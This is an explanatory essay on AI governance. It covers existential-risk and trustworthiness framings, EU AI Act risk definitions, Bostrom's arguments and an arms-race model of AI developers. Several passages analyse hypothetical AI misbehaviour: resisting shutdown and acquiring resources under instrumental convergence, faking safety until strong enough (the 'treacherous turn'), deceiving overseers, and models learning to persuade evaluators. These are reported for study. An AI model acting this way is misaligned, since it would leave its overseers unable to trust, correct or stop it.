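# Existential risk and trustworthiness in AI governance: how the agenda was set, changed and changed again

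## What existential risk and trustworthy AI mean in governance

AI governance means the norms, institutions, policies and laws that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. It includes treaties, statutes, technical standards and the rules that companies set for themselves. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, an early research agenda for the field, distinguished it from the related technical field of AI safety. Under this division, safety researchers study how to build AI, and governance researchers study the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it.

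People in AI governance disagree about which harms it should mainly prevent. Some want to stop AI from destroying humanity or its prospects. Others want AI systems to be reliable and to treat people lawfully and fairly. Dafoe wrote his agenda for the first group. He said it focused on extreme risks because its readers cared most about extreme stakes, and that this focus did not mean such risks were probable or the most important. A later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, defined its subject more broadly, as the governance of "existing and future AI systems".

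### Misalignment, superintelligence and existential risk

A misaligned AI system pursues goals that its designers or humanity did not intend. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, describes two ways this can happen. In goal misspecification, developers give the system an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answers that human evaluators judged correct. The models became better at convincing the evaluators but no better at answering correctly. In goal misgeneralisation, a system draws the wrong general lesson from its training. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

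Neither fault requires malice or consciousness, and either can be minor. Bengio and colleagues also count a chatbot that threatened to blackmail a user as misaligned. Alignment, the effort to make systems do what people intend, bears on human survival only when a system is very capable. The extreme case is superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains that matter.

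Loss of control, in which humans can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system, is the step between a misbehaving chatbot and a disaster. Bengio and colleagues break it into three conditions: the system must have capabilities such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself, it must tend to use them against people's intentions, and someone must have deployed it with the access and permissions to do damage. They also recognise a passive form, in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they gradually lose control.

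The term existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as a risk whose outcome would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) lists three ways to meet the definition even if humanity survives: it never reaches technological maturity, reaches it in an irremediably flawed form, or reaches it and then ruins its prospects. A stable world regime that permanently blocked technological change would qualify. Bostrom does not count a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, because humanity as a whole could recover. Such a war is a catastrophic risk, a looser term for a risk of mass death or very large damage, up to and including extinction. Legislators who use that term define it with thresholds.

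### Three meanings of "risk"

Bostrom grades a risk by its scope, severity and probability. By probability he means the confidence a reasonable observer would have on present evidence. Before the first atomic test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure at the time.

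Bostrom also allows for mistakes in the risk assessment. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is one chance in a thousand that the analysis contains a fatal error. If it does, suppose the disaster has one chance in a thousand of happening. The possibility of error then contributes 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million, which is a thousand times the analysts' own figure. This is a sound point about rare disasters, but it is hard for a regulator to apply, because a regulator cannot inspect a degree of confidence the way an engineer inspects a brake. Bostrom conceded that estimates of total existential risk rely heavily on subjective judgment.

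The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, defines risk in similar terms. The Act's list of definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, defines it as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Lawmakers used this definition for a quite different purpose: risk-based regulation, in which legal duties grow with the harm that a use of AI is likely to do. *Risk levels*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists spam filters and customer service chatbots among the many applications that face few rules or none. Higher tiers face stricter rules, and uses in the top tier are banned. Smuha, in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation.

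The Act has no general definition of "high-risk", the label that triggers its heaviest duties short of a ban. Carey (2025) points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* that a system earns the label through its function, for example as a safety component, or through the sector where it is used. A company therefore starts by checking a list of uses. Nobody has to estimate the odds of human extinction to apply this scheme, and a law can be entirely risk-based without addressing extinction.

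Financial regulators use "systemic risk" for a failure that cascades through a whole network of banks and markets. The AI Act applies the term to general-purpose AI models, also called foundation models, which can do many different tasks. Article 3 ties it to models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones, and to large effects on the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The examples in *Recital 110*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, include problems of control and alignment, models that copy themselves or train other models, help with making weapons, discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy. The recital mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city or community, but not extinction.

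The EU's term "systemic risk" covers some of the ways people fear an existential disaster could happen, along with other kinds of harm. Carey complains that legislators used it as a proxy for their own uncertainty. The Act sorts uses of AI into tiers, but it classes a general-purpose model only as posing systemic risk or not, and it leaves companies to decide much of what that risk consists of. The term is no more settled elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues apply "systemic risks" to effects on jobs and human autonomy, and put loss of control under malfunctions.

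### Two framings, four questions

Risk-centred governance aims first to prevent extreme harm, above all extinction or loss of control. Trustworthiness-centred governance asks whether an AI system is lawful, ethical and robust enough for people to rely on it. These criteria come from the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), in which an expert group developed them into seven requirements, from human oversight to accountability.

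| Question | Risk-centred governance | Trustworthiness-centred governance |
|---|---|---|
| What harm do people fear? | Extinction, permanent loss of humanity's potential, loss of control | Errors, accidents, discrimination, opaque decisions, breaches of privacy |
| What do they regulate? | A capability, including one that no system yet has | A system in use, judged against its purpose |
| What do they accept as evidence? | Arguments, forecasts, tests for dangerous capabilities | Audits, documentation, performance tests, reported incidents |
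| Whom do they protect? | Humanity as a whole, including future generations | Users and other identifiable people |

The sharpest disagreement is over evidence. Bostrom argued that trial and error cannot work for existential risks, since nobody would be left to learn from the error, so people must act on foresight and accept the sacrifices this requires. Product regulators, by contrast, learn from failures. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment, all of which an inspector can investigate afterwards. Bengio and colleagues call this predicament the "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers may entrench rules that do not work if they act early, or leave society exposed if they wait for proof. Testing what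 a model can do is a partial way out because it provides data now, but it still takes an argument to show that a test score implies a risk of disaster.

Many writers have described this divide as one between near-term and long-term issues. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed dropping those labels. He noted that many experts had cut their forecasts for the critical breakthrough from decades to single-digit years, and that it is confusing to call something "long-term" if it may happen this decade. Häggström says he sympathizes mostly with AI safety, but his point about dates holds however serious one thinks the danger is. The framings differ in the harm they start from, and when that harm might arrive is a separate question.

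The two traditions also overlap, so the word "trustworthy" alone no longer shows which one a document comes from. The European guidelines call for a fallback plan in case a system goes wrong, and one of their requirements extends to future generations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has "trustworthy" in its subtitle, and its first chapter includes a section on assessing loss of control.

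### Where rights come in

Rights-based governance starts from the legal rights of the people an AI system affects, and from remedies for breaches. Trustworthiness is a quality of the system, but the two approaches overlap because the guidelines require systems to obey the law and call for accessible redress.

The expert group turned its requirements into a checklist that developers could use to assess themselves. Where lawfulness, ethics and robustness conflict, the only guidance in the text reproduced by AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* is that "society should endeavour to align them". When something goes wrong, someone with an enforceable right can take a complaint to an authority or a court without waiting for that alignment, and a good average score for the system does not answer the complaint. Critics call the use of ethics talk to avoid or delay binding rules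 "ethics washing", and a voluntary checklist is open to that abuse in a way that an enforceable right is not.

EU lawmakers put both ideas into one statute, the AI Act. Its purpose under Article 1 is to promote "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, according to the text held by AGORA, an online collection of AI laws.

### A hiring model and a research agent

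A company might score job applications with a model trained on its past hiring decisions. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk areas, as the *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) shows. An inspector concerned with trustworthiness can already check the training data for past prejudice, compare error rates for men and women, and ask whether a human reviews rejections. But she may miss a single applicant whom the model wronged even though its averages were fine, and a rights lawyer would start with that applicant.

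An analyst whose first concern is extinction would probably pay little attention to the hiring model. Bostrom's 2002 chart of risks uses a stolen car as its example of a personal, endurable harm, and a lost job belongs in the same category. Thousands of unfair rejections would be a serious injustice, but humanity could recover from it. The analyst might still notice that a model that learns to copy past recruiters when the company wanted good workers has a misspecified goal, a minor form of the fault that worries alignment researchers. The analyst might also see a risk of the passive form of loss of control if most employers, banks and courts handed their decisions to such models.

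Frontier agents are among the most capable AI systems. One that writes code, runs experiments and helps to build its own successor is close to the central case for risk-centred governance. Häggström singles out the ability to do AI research as especially crucial because, once AI matches people at it, development may become orders of magnitude faster, leaving humans less time to notice and correct a misaligned system.

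Some of this is now measurable. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still judged that agents reliably failed on longer tasks. By November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly, though they were also becoming harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). The models' judgment lagged behind, and when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

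METR also examined how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the gain. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses.

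The inspector from the hiring case could usefully check whether this agent does what its operators ask, keeps logs and can be stopped by a person, since all of these bear on loss of control. But the agent could pass every test and still produce the outcome that risk-centred governance exists to prevent. Greater reliability makes it a better product and also a faster route to more powerful successors, whose alignment nobody has yet checked. The Act has a similar gap. Recital 110 lists models that train other models as a concern, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. On a plain reading, that exception could cover an agent that a company keeps for its own laboratory.

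An analyst focused on existential risk also has blind spots here. She can set aside whose personal data went into the agent, how much energy it uses and whose jobs it replaces, because humanity would survive these problems. A rights lawyer would take up the personal data but would struggle with the danger from the agent's successors, because no identifiable person has yet suffered a wrong from it.

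### From 2002 to December 2026

Bostrom published his definition of existential risk in 2002 and refined it in 2013. Dafoe's governance agenda appeared in 2018, and the European expert group presented its guidelines in April 2019. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, while negotiators were still working on the text. Governments held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, then met in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in India in 2026. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, its rules for general-purpose models began to apply a year later, and its high-risk duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. METR published its findings on AI-driven research at Anthropic in November 2026.

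## How the argument about superintelligence became a policy problem, 2002 to 2014

In 2002, Bostrom listed the ways humanity might end and gave badly programmed superintelligence a single paragraph. He ranked sudden disasters roughly by likelihood and put this one fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and gets shut down. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. In 2014 he published a book on the subject, *Superintelligence*.

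The early writers at first saw reasons to develop advanced AI sooner. In 2002 Bostrom thought it desirable to get superintelligence early because it could help with other dangers, for instance by speeding up defences against nanotechnology. Burden (2023), in *From Turing’s Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, describes a similar outlook at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. The institute's staff later gave up trying to hasten such systems and turned to working on their dangers.

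The case for prioritizing those dangers combines a moral claim about how much humanity's survival matters with several technical claims about why advanced AI might end it.

### The value of a very small reduction in risk

In his 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom began with a deliberately modest forecast. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for about a century. The number of future lives is then:

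10⁹ people × 10⁹ years ÷ 10² years per life = 10¹⁶ lives

The forecast of 10¹⁶ future lives assumes that nobody settles another planet or runs a mind on a computer. Cutting the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million, in expectation. That figure is an average over all possible outcomes, including the tiny chance that the action saves everyone and the near-certainty that it saves nobody.

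Bostrom also considered minds that run on computers, for which he gave a lower bound of 10⁵⁴ years of experience. Even if that figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (Multiplying the figures gives far more than that, but the difference doesn't affect the decision.) Because the stakes were so large, his 2002 paper had already proposed a practical rule called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. He offered it as a rule of thumb, since people have other moral aims.

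The calculation treats the whole future as safe once humanity survives the present danger, but humanity would also have to survive every later century. Thorstad begins with this problem of cumulative risk in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a series of posts arguing that such estimates are inflated. Suppose that in Bostrom's example the chance of extinction is 1% in every century, indefinitely. Humanity can then expect about a hundred centuries of life, or 10¹¹ lives, and the same tiny cut in this century's risk saves 1,000 lives instead of a hundred million. For it to save a hundred million, the risk in later centuries would have to fall to about one in ten million per century, or lower.

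Defenders reply that the present is unusually dangerous and that the risk will fall later, perhaps because humanity spreads into space or because a well-designed superintelligence protects it. They could be right, but the moral claim would then depend on a technological forecast. The objection from cumulative risk also mainly undermines appeals to minuscule probabilities. Even with a permanent 1% risk per century, cutting this century's risk by a full percentage point would save a billion lives in expectation.

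Those appeals have other problems. Nobody can tell whether a grant or a law has changed the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred million. If a large enough benefit can outweigh any amount of doubt, a person can justify almost any project by promising a larger future. Some philosophers also deny that people who may never exist have a claim on the living. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed the assumptions behind 81 academic papers on existential AI risk, cite one author who rejects such concern for the far future as "utter folly". They describe longtermism, the school of thought that gives great weight to the far future, as valuing future lives above present ones. But Bostrom's calculation counts every life equally, and future people outweigh present ones only because there could be so many more.

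The best reply to all of these objections is to count only people alive today. In 2002 Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the probability of existential disaster from all causes below 25%, and he added that even 1% would deserve very serious attention. About six billion people were alive at the time, so a 1% chance of extinction meant an expected loss of 60 million lives. A finance ministry could put that figure into an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. But the analysis would be only as reliable as the 1% estimate, which for AI depends on the technical claims.

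### From intelligence to loss of control

For years people complained that nobody had set those claims out properly. The AI researcher Goertzel, in *The Singularity Institute’s Scary Idea (and Why I Don’t Buy It)*, wrote that he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had published on the subject and had still not found a clear logical argument. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, agreed that its structure was "rarely, if ever, explicitly laid out" and supplied one. In outline, it runs as follows:

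1. People could build an AI system with a decisive strategic advantage over human intelligence.
2. They might be unable to control such a system.
3. A system's intelligence does not determine its goals, so the system could have goals that conflict with human values.
4. Whatever its final goals, it would probably adopt subgoals that harm human interests.
5. People could therefore build an AI system that poses an existential threat.

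The conclusion is only that this could happen. Vold and Harris deliberately assign no probabilities, but a government deciding what to spend or forbid needs at least a rough estimate, which requires judging how likely each premise is and not just whether it is possible.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called the third premise the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He argued that a system might plan brilliantly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truths. This was his reply to the obvious objection that a truly intelligent being would recognise what is right and act on it. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his own future pain unless it will fall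 on a Tuesday, and who may be irrational but could still be an excellent planner.

If the thesis is right, nobody can count on AI becoming kinder as it becomes more capable. Developers must deliberately give it acceptable goals, and someone must check that they have succeeded. But the thesis is about which AIs could exist, and Bostrom acknowledged in a footnote that it does not show how easy it would be to give an AI any particular goal. A later defence, *Arguing orthogonality published form*, goes further, arguing that if humans can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, but this does not settle which goals they will produce. Bostrom guessed that a superintelligence that cared only about the digits of pi would be easier to build than one with human values. Developers have since built their leading systems by training them on huge amounts of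 human writing, which makes them less likely to build an AI that cares only about pi by accident. Training can still go wrong in less extreme ways, as it did with the agent that kept returning to the place where its coin used to be.

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things will usually help an agent, whatever it ultimately wants. Bostrom listed five: surviving, keeping its present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. An agent whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate no more once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. Even an agent with a modest goal could keep using more resources. Bostrom imagined one whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could always use more resources to recheck the count, as long as it could do so without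 sacrificing anything it valued.

Adding an effective off switch is hard. Burden summarises work by Soares and colleagues on a system whose designers assign a value to being shut down. If the value is too low, the system has a reason to resist. If it is too high, the system has a reason to provoke its overseers into pressing the button. If the designers try to make the system exactly indifferent to shutdown, it has an incentive to take large gambles and force a shutdown whenever the gambles turn out badly.

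If this premise is right, a harmless purpose does not make a very powerful system safe, which is a problem for regulators who sort AI by purpose, as the EU later did. Any means of stopping such a system would also have to work before it became powerful, because afterwards it might resist changes. The premise is most convincing for a system that pursues an open-ended goal and has no serious rivals, and is weaker for ordinary systems. Bostrom allowed that an agent might not find it worthwhile to gather resources if it had no easy way to do so, and that powerful rivals would complicate the reasoning in ways nobody yet understood. Burden questions the assumption that an agent always maximises its expected utility. Humans do not, so human-level intelligence evidently does not require it.

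An AI might also cooperate while humans can still correct it, then act against them once it is strong enough to succeed. Bostrom called this change a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence*. He had already raised the idea in his 2012 paper, where he wrote that if an agent came to expect to compute more digits of pi by destroying humanity than by cooperating, "its behavior would instantly take a sinister turn".

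For a regulator, this may be the most troublesome premise, because it makes a good safety record weaker evidence of safety. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is pretending to be safe. A safe system always passes her tests, and a pretender passes them 95% of the time. When the system passes, she should lower her estimate only to about 9.5%. If the tests caught 95% of pretenders, a pass would lower it to about 0.6%. A pass is reassuring only to the extent that a dangerous system would have failed, so a hundred tests that such a system could recognise and pass would add very little.

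In a draft chapter later published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky (2006) suggested holding AI developers to the standard of bridge engineers. Engineers only have to choose one design they understand and add a safety margin, without predicting whether an arbitrary structure will hold a 30-ton vehicle. He feared that AI researchers would instead assemble working parts without understanding the whole and then persuade themselves that the result was friendly. His standard remains reasonable, though a strict version would have stopped developers from releasing most modern AI, since they cannot fully explain how their models work. Advocates of the treacherous turn argument hold that good behaviour is compatible with danger, so they need to say what observation would count against their view. Tests that give a system an apparent chance to misbehave unobserved are a partial answer.

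In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a better successor, which could design a better one still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky added that people misjudge how quickly AI might overtake them because they think of intelligence as ranging from a village idiot to Einstein. On a scale from amoebas to humans, the two are very close together, and a machine could pass both before anyone had adjusted. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) debated such a fast takeoff at length in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. Hanson, an economist, expected many smaller advances spread across many organisations.

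A simple equation shows where they differ. Suppose AI capability, I, grows at a rate proportional to Iᵖ. If p exceeds 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which produces an explosion. If p equals 1, growth is exponential, and every doubling takes the same time. If p is less than 1, each doubling takes longer. Good's argument shows that more capable systems would contribute to further progress, but it does not show that p exceeds 1.

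There are reasons to think it might not. Vold and Harris report that Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report*, suggested that every form of intelligence may run into a "wall" of exponentially growing complexity. They also discuss obstacles identified by the philosopher David Chalmers: a system might lack the motivation to improve itself, find that the drawbacks outweighed the gains, or run short of resources. Thorstad, in a paper that Bareis and colleagues discuss, pointed to slowing hardware growth, declining research productivity and physical limits on transistors. METR's assessment of Anthropic has since made the feedback hard to dismiss. But the rough doubling of pace that METR found is compatible with all three cases, because it does not show what the next improvement will do.

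If takeoff is fast, governments would have to prepare their rules, inspectors and emergency powers in advance. The EU's AI Act took about three years to go from proposal to entry into force, and an intelligence explosion could be over in less time. A slow takeoff would give governments more time to learn from smaller accidents and would weaken the case for acting before the evidence is in. A fast takeoff would also give the first successful developer an enormous advantage, and that prospect affects how developers behave long beforehand.

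### Why a careful developer might take risks

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of that competition. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

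A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

Capability and safety are on the same scale, so a capability lead of 0.2 makes up for exactly 0.2 of extra safety, and does not mean that a team is 20% ahead. The number μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 0.1, a team can overcome any capability gap by giving up slightly more than 0.1 of safety. If μ is 10, cutting corners rarely changes the winner.

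Suppose first that every team knows every other team's capability. The leader has a lead of Δ over the runner-up and chooses safety s. If the runner-up lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). To overtake, it must drop its own safety just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about s − Δ. It will let the leader win as long as:

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e

The leader takes as many precautions as it can without giving the runner-up an incentive to overtake it, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, capped at 1.

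With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses safety of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up would get 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 by conceding. It would gain nothing by overtaking, because it would have to cut its own safety to about 0.2 and would therefore get about the same. With the same lead, the chance of disaster rises to 80% if enmity is 1, while the leader takes every precaution if enmity is 0.2 or less.

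More rivals make the race closer. The average gap between the best team and the second-best is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth with five. With a smaller lead, the best team can take fewer safety precautions before a rival overtakes it.

If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, a team that cuts safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing to a rival raises its expected payoff by se, so the better odds add εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en), again with a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to 1, so it takes risks only when x is below en − e + 1.

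With μ = 2 and e = 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33.3% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 60.0% | 66.7% | 67.2% |

The two-team row shows most clearly why knowledge can increase the danger. When the teams know nothing about their own or each other's strength, both choose total safety because cutting corners would improve their odds too little to justify the danger. Once a team learns that it is weak, or a leader learns that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to take risks. A team that learns it is far ahead cannot offset this added risk, because it cannot raise its safety above 1.

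There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know every team's capability than to know only their own. With two teams, μ = 0.4 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 73% when capabilities are public and 82% when they are private. Adding teams can also reduce the risk when capabilities are private and skill matters a lot, because a weak winner becomes less likely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 6, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 2.1% to 0.5%.

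Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it would help to merge teams, build trust between countries and favour technical approaches that offer little reward for taking risks. They were less confident about secrecy, because hiding capabilities can make agreements harder to reach. Their result gives reason to doubt that all transparency is good, but it applies only to information about capability, not to letting inspectors verify a team's precautions. A team that could see its rival being careful might be more willing to be careful itself.

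The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on Armstrong and colleagues' assumptions that the first AI would be transformative and that precautions always slow a team down. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper, *AI arms race*, objected that developers may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work at all, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. Accounting for either could weaken the race in the model.

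The teams also do not share Bostrom's view of the stakes. If they regarded extinction as the loss of 10¹⁶ lives, they would hardly care which team succeeded, unless they thought a rival would squander the future too. Their enmity would be close to zero, which in the model removes nearly all the danger when teams know every team's capability or no team's, although weaker teams still take risks when each team knows only its own. A developer who talks about extinction and still races therefore probably has some further belief, for example that its rivals would be much less careful or would use the technology terribly. The model can represent bad outcomes from a rival's victory through enmity (e), but it gives every team the same enmity, and no team can check whether its fears about the others are justified.

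### What later reviewers found missing

Bareis and colleagues studied how academic papers made an uncontrollable AI seem plausible. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 and narrowed 233 records to 81 peer-reviewed papers. At least two of the researchers read each paper. They found loose definitions of general AI, frequent appeals to consciousness or sentience, and bold predictions with little support.

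The complaint about consciousness applies more to some of those papers than to the original argument, because neither orthogonality nor instrumental convergence requires a machine to be aware of anything. Bostrom's 2012 paper begins by warning against attributing human motives to machines, and its definition of intelligence does not involve inner experience. Yudkowsky described an experiment in which people read stories about a supercomputer with sensors covering the whole Earth and still pictured it as humanlike.

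Their criticism of the probabilities is stronger. The estimates that Bareis and colleagues collected range from a suggestion that a particular kind of language-based agent could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%, to an argument that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. They argue that such exact figures make speculation look like measurement. Bostrom at least labelled his 25% a "subjective opinion", but people often repeat a number without its caveat. The sensible response for policymakers is to ask which decisions would change if the estimate were ten times too high. Some precautions, such as paying for safety research, would still be justified, but a proposal to use force against another country might not be.

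Bareis and colleagues also found that almost none of the papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, data centres and politics. Much of the early argument has the same gap, treating the system as an isolated agent pursuing its goals, with little about who owns it or pays for its electricity. The racing model is a partial exception because its danger comes entirely from human competition, but even there capability is assigned at random. The gap matters for policy because a government can restrict chip sales or inspect a data centre, but can do very little about a researcher's sudden insight.

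The review does not refute the argument. It accepts that such futures can be neither proved nor disproved, and a danger can be real even if people describe it dramatically. Because it covers only peer-reviewed papers, it also gives an incomplete picture of a debate that, as it acknowledges, takes place largely in books, blogs and commentaries. It calls on researchers to pay more attention to how people build and use AI now, partly because, it argues, talk of extinction diverts attention from present harms. That claim needs its own evidence.

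### What the early writers wanted governments to do

In 2002, Bostrom proposed ways to reduce existential risks of every kind. He called for more research, observing that scholars had written more about the life-habits of the dung fly than about existential risks. He wanted an international framework to share the costs of prevention, because every country benefits when one reduces the risk and each is tempted to let the others pay. He doubted that a ban on any commercially valuable technology could be fully effective, so he recommended "differential technological development", which meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. For AI, this means trying to develop reliable methods of control before building the systems that need them.

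He also argued that states should be ready, as a last resort, to attack a country that refused to regulate a technology capable of destroying the world. His example was nanotechnology. Countries that would not join a monitoring regime would face persuasion, then pressure, then force no greater than necessary, perhaps with compensation afterwards for their people. Acting before there is conclusive evidence is most dangerous here, because if the forecast is wrong, the attacker has started a war to prevent a disaster that was never going to happen, and nobody may ever be able to prove the mistake.

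Yudkowsky had less faith in politics. In his chapter, he distinguished strategies that need most of the world to cooperate from local ones that a small group can carry out, and he generally preferred the local ones. He reasoned that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than pushing through a global political change. A local strategy makes sense if one careful team can solve the problem for everyone. In the racing model, however, a careful team that gives up too much speed loses to a less careful one, so its members have a reason to want rules that also bind their rivals.

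Neither Bostrom's 2002 list nor the racing paper specified a legal duty for AI developers or an agency to enforce one. *Superintelligence* brought the problem to many more people in 2014. Bareis and colleagues recall that Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat" the same year. Musk and Bill Gates praised the book, and Burden thinks the publicity may have contributed to the surge in research and funding that followed.

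## The first AI governance agendas, 2015 to 2018

In the first days of January 2015, six months after Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together with economists, lawyers and philosophers at a private conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico. The institute, a think tank, had started work the year before. According to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the founders of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google owned, sat on the scientific committee with senior researchers from Google and Microsoft. Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk took part, but only one of the four main sessions was about an intelligence explosion. The others covered jobs, law, and how and when people might build human-level AI.

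An open letter followed within days. By 11 January more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers had signed it, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), eventually drew more than 11,000 signatures. In a short, mild text, the signatories called for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and wrote that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not mention extinction or superintelligence, and they asked nothing of governments. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became a prominent sceptic about extinction, could therefore sign the same letter as Yudkowsky. The mild wording attracted a large part of the profession, but a signature is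 poor evidence that someone feared for humanity's survival.

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) described the research that the signatories had in mind. It put near-term work first: forecasting which jobs machines would take, deciding who is liable when a self-driving car crashes, protecting privacy, and defining "meaningful human control" over weapons. It divided the engineering into verification (did I build the system right?), validity (did I build the right system?), security against tampering, and control (if I built it wrong, can I fix it?). For example, a robot vacuum cleaner instructed to clean up as much dirt as possible has a validity problem, because it can follow its instructions exactly and still leave the floor dirty by repeatedly emptying its container and cleaning up the same dirt.

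Russell and colleagues compared long-term safety research to home insurance. To justify a modest investment, the chance that AI would surpass people at most mental tasks only had to be more than negligible, and they thought few researchers could confidently call it negligible. They recalled that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. This argument is easier to accept than Bostrom's multiplication of future lives, but it justifies less. People insure their homes because the premium is small compared with the value of the house, so the same reasoning does not justify an expensive measure, such as a long halt to AI development, without a better estimate of the danger.

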